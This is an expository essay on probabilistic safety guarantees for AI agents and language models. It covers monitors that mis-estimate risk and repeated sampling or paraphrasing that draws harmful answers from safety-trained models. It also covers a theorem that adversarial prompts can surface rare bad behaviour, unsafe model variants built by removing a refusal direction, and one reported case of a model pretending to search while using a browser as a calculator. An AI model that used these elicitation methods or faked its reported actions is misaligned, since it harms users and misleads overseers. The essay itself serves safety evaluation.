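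ProbGuard's standard remedy is *Laplace smoothing*, which adds one imaginary observation to each transition between the chain's states that the engineer considers possible. These transitions then all have nonzero probabilities, but their estimated probabilities depend partly on the imaginary observations. Suppose the car stays in one state for thousands of steps and can leave it only by arriving or colliding. If the logs contain 30 arrivals and no collisions, smoothing turns these counts into 31 and 1, and the predicted chance of a collision is 1/32, or about 3%. With a tenth of an observation instead of a whole one, it would be about 0.3%, and we can't tell from the logs which figure is closer to the truth.

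Wang and Wei used smoothing for the household agent but used raw frequencies for driving, because a car tends to stay in the same state for so long that the guarantee with smoothing would require an impractical number of runs. Using raw frequencies leaves the driving experiments open to this problem.

More data helps, but only to a degree. Wang and Wei calculate that raw frequencies need between 185 and 1,016 driving runs for the predicted probability to be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. The household chains, with smoothing, need between 530 and about 100,000. An event that happens once in a thousand runs still has a 36% chance of never appearing in 1,016 runs. And with a margin of 0.1, a predicted safety of 100% only supports a true figure of at least 90%. Wang and Wei acknowledge that 30 runs fall well short of these numbers, and present the experiments as a test of whether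 the warnings are useful.

An engineer who only wants to know whether safety holds with probability one could search the graph of all transitions considered possible, including those absent from the logs. That would avoid giving a transition zero probability just because it was never logged. But in an open environment almost every state has some possible route to an accident, so the answer would nearly always be no.

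The choice of states can cause errors that more data cannot remove. In one of Wang and Wei's examples, an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The state is the same one minute after the agent leaves as it is after nine minutes, so the predicted risk is the same too. Shorter time bands would fix this, but they would add states and therefore require more logged runs.

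### Detectors that make the same mistakes

A monitor can also calculate risk from the error rates of its detectors, without a learned chain. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that removes confidential data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file contains confidential data with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the tool that removes the data fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the first file leaks data with probability 0.09, and the total risk is

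$$0.09+0.2-0.09\cdot0.2=27.2\%.$$

But the tool might fail only on files with confidential data, which would raise the probability that the first file leaks from 0.09 to 0.1. The second file might also be confidential only in cases where the first doesn't leak. The risk would then be $0.1+0.2=30\%$, the highest value consistent with the three probabilities. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one if it calculated the risk as if the events were independent.

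The independence assumption can cause much larger errors. Suppose the agent runs the same tool twice on the same file, and each run has a 10% chance of failing. If the runs are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But the tool may well miss the same data both times, in which case the chance is still 10%.

The exact worst case takes too long to compute for runs with many facts, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve an easier problem that considers the facts only in pairs, and prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case. They tested the method on recorded agent runs with randomly generated error rates. It caught every action whose worst-case risk was above the threshold, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were above the threshold. A method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of such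 actions in one of the two sets of runs. These figures measure how accurately each method calculates the worst case, not how often an agent leaked data.

The method depends on reasonable error rates for the detectors. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend using an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate, which can be zero even for a detector that sometimes fails. If a detector makes no errors in 100 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3%.

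The worst-case bound becomes uninformative on long runs. If an agent merges 50 files and each has a 2% chance of containing confidential data, the worst-case risk for the merged file is 100%, because it could be that no two files are ever confidential together, in which case the chances add up. The risk would be 64% if the files were independent, and only 2% if they were always confidential together. An engineer who knows how the risks are related can use that to calculate a tighter bound. Otherwise, the monitor will eventually block almost everything the agent tries to send.

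## Whether a failure of probability zero can be ignored

A sender that repeats its message until delivery never delivers it on one possible run. Engineers usually ignore such a run. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. In the probability model, the failing runs together have probability zero.
2. The real system behaves as the probability model describes.
3. An event of probability zero should carry no weight in a decision.

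If all three claims are true, a guarantee with probability one is as good in practice as a guarantee on every run. Objections to these claims draw on subjects ranging from computer arithmetic to the philosophy of chance.

### Probabilities that round to one

The argument holds only if the failure probability is exactly zero, and a computer may report zero when the true value is just very small. A sender that gives up after 17 attempts fails with probability $10^{-17}$. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a number that close to 1 other than 1 itself, so a program that calculates the chance of success gets exactly 1, which implies a failure probability of zero. Calculating the chance of failure directly is safer, because the same format can store numbers as small as $10^{-300}$.

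A perfect test record can't show that a failure has probability zero, and a published proof may be wrong, as Clark's theorem about control under continuous noise was. These are reasons to check a claim of zero probability, but not to reject all such claims. The proof for the sender with unlimited attempts gives exactly zero, and a graph search on a finite Markov chain can establish a zero probability just as exactly.

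### When the real system differs from the model

Suppose the sender's channel loses each attempt with probability 0.1, as in the model, but in one case out of a thousand the receiver is switched off for good. Then 10.09% of first attempts fail instead of 10%, a difference an engineer would hardly notice in the logs. But the message now has a one in a thousand chance of never arriving.

Long streaks of losses would reveal the problem. Three losses in a row have probability 0.001 with a working receiver, so after three losses the odds that the receiver is off are about even. After six, the probability that it is off is 99.9%. An engineer who sees a very long streak of losses should therefore conclude that the model is wrong rather than that something almost impossible is happening.

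If a model gives failure probability zero but is wrong with probability $q$, and the system fails with probability $r$ when the model is wrong, the total probability of failure is $qr$. With $q$ at 1% and $r$ at one in a thousand, that is one in 100,000. Transitions missing from a learned probability model are a common source of model errors.

This objection applies to sure guarantees too, since they also cover only the runs that the model allows. But a sure guarantee depends only on a correct list of possible steps, whereas a probability-one guarantee usually also depends on chance behaving as the model describes. In Ben-Or's consensus protocol, for example, someone who rigged the coin flips might stop the computers from ever deciding, but couldn't make them decide on different values.

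A guarantee that relies on chance can fail if an opponent can predict the random choices. Suppose a sender picks one of ten radio channels at random for each attempt, and a jammer can block only one channel at a time. If the jammer can't predict the choice, each attempt gets through with probability 0.9, and the run in which every attempt fails has probability zero. If it can, it blocks every attempt, and that run has probability one.

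By the rule for accumulating risks, a jammer that must leave every attempt at least a 1% chance of success, whatever has happened before, can only delay the message. If it can instead cut the chance of success at attempt $k$ to $1/(k+1)^2$, it can stop the message forever with probability one half. An engineer who expects an opponent should therefore look for a fixed positive lower limit on the chance of success that holds after every history.

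### Pseudo-random numbers

Many programs get their random numbers from a *pseudo-random generator*, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The jammer above could predict every channel if it worked out the seed.

Even without an opponent, a pseudo-random generator changes what termination with probability one means. Suppose a program's only source of chance is a seed picked uniformly from $2^{32}$ possibilities, about 4.3 billion. On a given input, each seed produces exactly one run, so every possible run has a probability of at least one in 4.3 billion. If the program terminates with probability one, it therefore terminates on every possible run, which makes sure and almost sure termination equivalent.

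This may make the program more reliable than the original probability model, or less. A program that tosses a simulated coin until it gets heads stops for every seed, provided that heads comes up somewhere in the sequence each seed produces. Now take a program that waits for 40 heads in a row. With a real coin it stops almost surely, after about 2.2 trillion tosses on average, or 37 minutes at a billion tosses a second. Suppose instead that it uses a generator with $2^{32}$ internal states, which produces one toss per state and goes through all the states before it repeats. The sequence has only $2^{32}$ places where a streak could begin. If the tosses look like those of a fair coin, each place begins a streak of 40 heads with probability $2^{-40}$, so the chance that the sequence contains one anywhere is at most

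$$2^{32}\cdot 2^{-40}=\frac1{256}.$$

So the program very likely never stops, whatever the seed. It would go through the whole sequence in about four seconds and then repeat it forever.

Good modern generators have far longer cycles, although a program that seeds one with 32 bits still has only 4.3 billion possible runs. Operating systems can keep adding physical noise, such as the exact timing of hardware events. The argument about seeds doesn't cover a system that does this, but the guarantee then depends on the noise source working.

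### The regularity principle

Some philosophers hold that only impossible events have probability zero, a principle called *regularity*. David Lewis wrote that "nothing with zero chance ever happens". If regularity is true, ignoring events of probability zero is harmless, but the argument for ignoring the all-failures run still fails, because that run is possible and so must have a positive probability.

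Its probability would have to be smaller than $0.1^n$ for every $n$, and no positive real number is that small. Defenders of regularity therefore use *infinitesimals*, which are positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson constructed a number system that contains them, the *hyperreals*, in which the usual rules of algebra still hold. In *Cardinality Arguments against Regular Probability Measures*, Hofweber (2014) argues that regular probabilities with hyperreal values exist for any collection of events, however large.

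Why would anyone want them? Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, examines several arguments, two of which concern learning from evidence. The usual formula for the probability of $A$ given evidence $B$ is

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)},$$

which is undefined if $P(B)=0$. Suppose a program draws a number uniformly from $[0,1]$, and we learn that it is either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7. We would like to give each a probability of one half, but the formula gives zero divided by zero. Easwaran replies that we can treat conditional probability as a basic notion and require only that $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(A\text{ and }B)$. This equation holds when $P(B)=0$, and it leaves us free to set $P(A\mid B)$ to one half.

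The other argument is that someone who gives an event probability zero will stubbornly keep it there. After a thousand losses, the all-failures run still has probability $0/0.1^{1000}=0$ in the model. But Easwaran points out that infinitesimals don't help, because an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that had zero or infinitesimal probability could make the event likely. If nobody can obtain such evidence, it isn't unreasonable to refuse to believe in the event.

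Easwaran also argues that an event's probability doesn't have to carry all the information about it, because the set of outcomes already shows whether the event is possible. An impossible event corresponds to the empty set. The set of outcomes also distinguishes sure events from almost sure ones. Ranking all events by likelihood is harder. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that proposals like Easwaran's rank possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample to their use as a general ranking.

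### An infinite sequence of heads

In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let $A$ be the event that every toss is heads, and $B$ the event that every toss after the first is heads.

1. $A$ happens exactly when the first toss is heads and $B$ happens.
2. The coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so $P(A)=\tfrac12P(B)$.
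3. $A$ and $B$ are events of exactly the same kind. In each, the same coin comes up heads at every toss of an endless sequence, and $B$ merely starts a second later. So $P(A)=P(B)$.
4. Therefore $P(A)=\tfrac12P(A)$, and the only solution is $P(A)=0$. This is true of hyperreal numbers as well as ordinary ones.
5. $A$ is possible, so a possible event has probability zero.

The dispute is about step 3. Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the two events differ in a relevant way, because the tosses in $B$ are only part of the tosses in $A$. That difference could explain a difference in probability.

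Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s Coin-Flipping Argument*, also denies step 3, but for a different reason. In the probability model, an event is a set of complete sequences. $A$ contains only the all-heads sequence, while $B$ also contains the sequence that starts with tails and is heads from then on. The two sets therefore can't have the same structure, and if every sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, $B$ should be twice as likely as $A$. Howson adds that mathematicians had constructed consistent models of this kind by 1975, so the fairness and independence of the tosses can't rule them out.

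Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, does not dispute any of Williamson's steps and defends step 3 against an earlier version of Howson's objection, on the grounds that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. $B$ concerns only what a coin does from the second toss onwards. Parker derives step 3 from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances. A defender of regularity has to reject one of them.

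Parker also discusses a version with a single throw of a dart, which picks a point on a circle with no direction favoured. Suppose we mark a point on the circle, then the points one radian further round, two radians, three, and so on forever. These points are all different because $\pi$ is irrational. If we rotate the marked points by one radian, we get the same set without its first point. If rotation doesn't change probabilities, the dart is equally likely to land in either set, so the first point has probability zero.

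The circle also provides an answer to Weintraub. It can be divided into seven equal arcs, each a little shorter than one radian, so a rotation of one radian moves each arc completely off itself. The group of marked points in each arc therefore shares no point with its rotated copy. If every group had the same probability as its copy, the totals would be equal too, and the first point would again have probability zero. So under regularity at least one group must differ in probability from its copy, even though neither is part of the other.

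Howson accepts that regular probabilities break such symmetries, but considers an infinitesimal error more than acceptable. That seems to weaken the case for regularity, because anyone who can tolerate infinitesimal errors can also use ordinary probabilities and assign the all-heads sequence probability zero. Howson doesn't defend regularity anyway, and dismisses Lewis's remark as bluster. Howson's examples show that regularity is consistent with a fair coin, but Parker's argument about its drawbacks is stronger.

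Whether the all-failures run has probability zero or an infinitesimal probability makes little difference to an engineer. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that infinite sequences of tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and that ordinary probability can handle the cases that do. Even if the run had an infinitesimal probability, a million-dollar loss on it would add less than a cent to the expected cost, so it could matter only in choosing between options whose expected costs were otherwise equal.

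### Two designs that differ on one run

A finite loss of probability zero adds nothing to the expected cost. If two designs cost the same and behave identically, except that one fails on a single run of probability zero, their expected costs are equal. But the design that never fails is better on that run and equally good on all the others. Decision theorists call this *weak dominance*, and many people would take it as a reason to choose that design.

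Expected value doesn't reflect this difference, even when the stakes are high. In *Standard decision theory corrected*, Vallentyne gives the example of a prize of a million dollars if any of a thousand states occurs, each with probability zero. The expected value is zero, the same as for no prize, yet nobody could do worse by accepting the prize. Pruss (2022) suggests that it wouldn't be crazy to be indifferent between getting a dollar for certain and getting a dollar unless a spinner stops at exactly 90 degrees.

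Symmetry gives a stronger reason to doubt weak dominance as a general rule. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss describes two bets on a fair spinner. Let $x$ be an irrational number of degrees. One bet pays a dollar if the spinner stops at $x$, $2x$, $3x$ and so on. The other pays at all those points and also at 0, so it weakly dominates. But the bets differ only in where we put the zero mark on the dial, and it is hard to see why a rational person should prefer one position to another. Pruss concludes that ignoring outcomes of zero or infinitesimal probability isn't a serious drawback.

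This doesn't defeat the case for the design that never fails, because a narrower rule is enough to support that design. The rule is to compare expected costs and, if they are equal, choose a design that can't fail over one that can. Moving the zero mark never changes whether a design can fail, so the rule treats Pruss's two bets alike. However, it can't rank two designs with equal expected costs if both have failing runs of probability zero.

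With ordinary probabilities, a design that is cheaper on *every* run also has a lower expected cost, provided that both expected costs exist and are finite. But some theories allow the expected costs to tie, because they don't require the probabilities of infinitely many separate events to add up. These theories allow a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, in which each ticket wins with probability zero. Suppose one design is always cheaper than another, by $1/n$ dollars when ticket $n$ wins. The first $N$ tickets together have probability zero, and all later ones save less than $1/N$ dollars, so the expected saving is below $1/N$ dollars for every $N$, which makes it zero.

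A forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, presents a proof that ties like this always arise in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice if there are countably many states. The theory uses a person's preferences to assign a probability to every set of states. The post tentatively suggests that an AI system that learned someone's preferences by fitting an expected-utility model might fail to recognise an option that is better in every state. A system that distinguished only finitely many states wouldn't have this problem, because the smallest improvement across those states would be positive.

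### When a sure guarantee is worth paying for

Two real designs seldom differ only in whether success is sure or almost sure. Suppose a message is worth a million dollars, and for one extra cent the sender can have a wired line to use after 20 losses in a row. The line always works in the model, so it makes the message's arrival sure rather than almost sure. But the sender needs the line only with probability $10^{-20}$, and the expected cost is lower without it. The design with the line doesn't weakly dominate either, because the plain sender is cheaper on nearly every run.

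The decision changes if the model might be wrong. If there is one chance in ten million that the wireless link is dead while the wired line still works, the plain sender has an expected loss of 10 cents, well above the price of the line. The break-even point is one chance in 100 million, and few engineers know their equipment well enough to be sure the chance is lower than that.

The argument therefore justifies ignoring the run in which every attempt fails, except to break a tie, provided the model is correct. It doesn't justify treating the plain sender as equal to the one with the wired line, because the line also protects against failures that the model left out.

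## Rare failures at the scale of deployment

The run on which every message is lost can have probability zero because it is infinitely long. A chatbot's answer is finite, so if a harmful answer is possible, it normally has a positive probability. A company that handles billions of messages a day therefore needs to know how large that probability is.

### Why every answer has a positive probability

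At each step, a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The softmax operation turns the $V$ scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+\dots+e^{z_V}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so a token with a finite score always has a positive probability. Safety training changes the scores, and lowering an unlikely token's score by 10 points divides its probability by about 22,000. Lowering the score by 20 points divides the probability by about 485 million. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive.

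A positive probability can still be negligible. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 1/10, that exact answer has probability $10^{-200}$, and nobody will ever see it. The total probability of all harmful answers matters more, and we can't determine it from the softmax formula alone.

Real software does give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a token's probability to zero if its score is more than about 104 points below the highest. Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens, but which tokens it discards depends on the text so far. Greedy decoding allows only one answer to each query, so chance enters only through the queries that users send.

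### What a mask rules out

An engineer can remove a token with a *mask*, which sets the token's score to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's probability is then exactly zero for every prompt, so it will not appear on any run if the software works correctly.

But a mask excludes strings of tokens, not meanings. If an engineer masks the token "password", the language model can still build the word from "pass" and "word", write "passcode", or answer in French. A mask works best when a program can check the rule exactly. For example, it can restrict an agent's next command to "read" or "list", so the agent can never issue "delete". That mask would still let the agent read a confidential file.

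A block outside the language model can do the same job. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, the database will reject any delete command the agent writes. This guarantee covers only the actions that are blocked, so an agent that can't delete a record may still be able to overwrite it with blanks. No exact rule exists for harmful text, so developers use classifiers, and a filter like InferenceGuard's can exclude only what its classifier recognises.

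### How often a rare failure happens

Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A million queries then produce one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example but gives the probability as about 1, which is the expected number of failures.

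Public chatbots handle far more than a million queries. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, even failures that a large test would probably miss happen daily:

| Chance of failure per message | Expected failures per day | Chance that a test of one million messages contains any |
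|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 0.1% |

The expected numbers are correct even if failures depend on one another, but the percentages assume independence. If one-in-a-million failures came in batches of a thousand, a test of a million messages would still contain one failure on average, but the chance of seeing any would be about 0.1%.

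An average failure rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. Every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or one query in a million might fail every time. A tester has to send the same query many times to tell these cases apart.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a collection that tests whether language models refuse, and added no jailbreaks. Five small, safety-trained open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with full sampling. A small language model judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

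| Language model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the increase is from one request to 56. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but beyond about 1,000 samples the order reversed.

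How fast the share grows depends on how many requests have a very low risk. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of a harmful answer, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the share of requests with no harmful answer in $N$ attempts is then about

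$$C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the shape of the curve. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have risks close to zero. With $\alpha=0.3$, ten times as many attempts halve the share that has produced nothing harmful. The formula implies that every request eventually produces a harmful answer, because a Beta distribution gives none of them a risk of exactly zero.

### Could the judge have made the harm up?

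With 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. About 198 of the 313 requests would then look unsafe even if none had produced a harmful answer.

The results for Olmo somewhat limit this explanation. Only 17.9% of Olmo's requests were flagged, so if the judge's false-positive rate were the same for every language model, it could be at most about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false positives would account for only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. They could explain all 74 only if the judge made mistakes about seven times as often on Llama's answers as on Olmo's.

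In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people graded 6,642 answers flagged by the same StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used, though at a lower threshold of 0.5. The graders found many of the answers harmless. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers, and their accuracy varied with which language model had written the answers. This was a hard test, because the first judge had already flagged every answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but report no human check of their own results.

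One remedy is to require several flagged answers per request. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and independent errors, only about one of the 313 requests would get five or more false flags, but the rule would also miss most requests whose true risk was 1 in 10,000. It also doesn't help much if the judge repeatedly misclassifies the same kind of answer. People could instead read the flagged answers, and there would be only a few per request for the rarest failures. Finding harmful answers that the judge missed would take far more work.

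*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its results for false positives. The correction lowered success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still found more harmful answers than a single attempt. So the increase that Angell and colleagues found is probably partly real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Importance sampling

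Ordinary sampling requires many answers to detect rare failures. If a harmful answer has probability 1 in 10,000, a test of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing none. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a second language model that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing $k$ answers from the unsafe version, the tester calculates

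$$\frac1k\left[\frac{P(x_1)}{Q(x_1)}h(x_1)+\dots+\frac{P(x_k)}{Q(x_k)}h(x_k)\right].$$

On average, this equals the original model's probability of a harmful answer, because each harmful $x$ is drawn with probability $Q(x)$ and has weight $P(x)/Q(x)$, and the product of the two is $P(x)$.

Suppose that only one harmful answer is possible, with probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the unsafe version, so its weight is $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is $250\times0.0002/500=0.0001$. This estimate is typically within about 5% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need about five million answers for the same precision.

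Real savings are smaller, because there are many harmful answers and their weights differ. Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by partly removing a direction associated with refusal from the language model's internal activity. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could also mix the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

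The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. Softmax ensures this in principle, but some answers may be so unlikely under $Q$ that they never appear in practice. Suppose that half of the original's risk comes from answers that the unsafe version gives once in a million samples. A test of 500 samples would almost always miss them, and the estimate would be about half the true risk. The formula is still correct on average, because the rare test that included one of these answers would enormously overestimate the risk.

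Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and left out requests whose samples contained nothing harmful. The agreement between the estimates and the samples therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but not the much smaller ones the method also produces, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request.

### Other ways to measure very small probabilities

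Research on this problem started with random queries rather than random answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random inputs to tiny transformers with one, two or four layers and always took the most likely next token. They estimated how often this would be a given token, for tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of transformer and input type, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

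One group of methods used importance sampling over inputs, while the other never had to find an input that produced the token. The second group's main method splits the network's final activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples provide 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it might work when dangerous inputs are too hard to find.

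Several groups worked on the problem in 2026. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for estimating and exploring rare answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a technique from statistical physics to Wu and Hilton's problem.

Liu and colleagues use a related method that needs no unsafe version. It pauses a batch of half-written answers, copies the ones that look dangerous and drops some of the others. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with weight 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies of these two and 50 of the rest. The dangerous group still has total weight 0.02, so each of its copies has weight 0.0004. If five of these copies end in a harmful answer and no other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer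 is $5\times0.0004=0.002$. A poor guess about which beginnings look dangerous makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues make the unsafe version by retraining the language model's weights. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this doesn't require examples of the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The largest network tested had 2.6 billion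 parameters, and the events were much easier to define than harm.

All these methods require access to a language model's internals or token probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. The researchers used it to estimate how often random prompts produce extremely long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates for real users.

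### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer can test perhaps a thousand queries carefully, but users will send many more, and some will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to predict how risky the worst query will be.

For each test query, they measure the probability $p$ of the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at the high end:

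$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. Among $n$ queries, the riskiest should have a score that about one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S=1/n$ gives the forecast

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

This means that if the risk is written as $10^{-k}$, $k$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred fails with probability $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in a thousand with probability $10^{-4}$. Then $k$ has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a factor of two thirds. The next two tenfold increases take it to 2.67 and 1.78, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should fail about 1.7% of the time.

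The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several Claude models from 2024. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high because it makes a system look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases.

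Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation. The probability of *any* harmful answer is larger and takes far more computation to measure. Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling to measure something closer to it in a smaller experiment, and the forecasts were still accurate.

Small risks accumulate over many queries, so the riskiest query isn't the only concern. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

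Angell and colleagues combined their own risk estimates with a similar forecast. They wrote 25 versions of each request, used 30% of the versions to predict the highest risk among the rest, and got good results. But they split the versions at random, so most of the queries treated as unseen were rewordings of requests in the test set. New users may ask about things that no test query resembles.

### When the queries change

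A failure rate depends on the queries as much as on the language model. Angell and colleagues asked another language model, Grok-3, to paraphrase 309 of the requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. Some paraphrases greatly changed the estimated risk. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

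Choosing the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so Angell and colleagues sampled again, drawing 100 ordinary samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B for a subset of 100 requests. At least one sample was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A developer who measures the rate of harmful answers on one wording may therefore learn little about what happens when users choose their own words.

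Developers can reduce this problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier release, has a new model write the next answer, and counts the failures. For GPT-5.4, most of the predicted failure rates were reasonably close, but the rate at which it used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted 1.7.

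Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the live product, not from new queries. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. But these were successive releases of similar systems, and Williams and colleagues warn that a new tool or a new kind of use could change the queries much more.

Some users look for dangerous queries on purpose. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring out bad behaviour however rare it is at first. They write the language model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

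$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is small but positive. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the text comes from the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to write raises these odds. This is the same ratio that a runtime monitor uses to tell a faulty device from a healthy one. If each sentence of such a prompt adds at least $\beta$ to the logarithm of the ratio on average, then some prompt of about

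$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences makes the whole mixture behave almost as badly as $P_-$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap in average behaviour on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=10$, three sentences are enough. Training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence to the prompt.

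The theorem's main assumptions are that the bad component keeps behaving badly on average after *every* prompt and that $P_+$ remains distinguishable from it however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as applying to any behaviour of positive probability, which is too broad. If each sentence a language model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, regardless of what came before, then harmful sentences have positive probability, but no prompt makes them more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because a component that kept writing harmful sentences at a much higher rate would have probability zero in the long run, so $\alpha$ would have to be zero.

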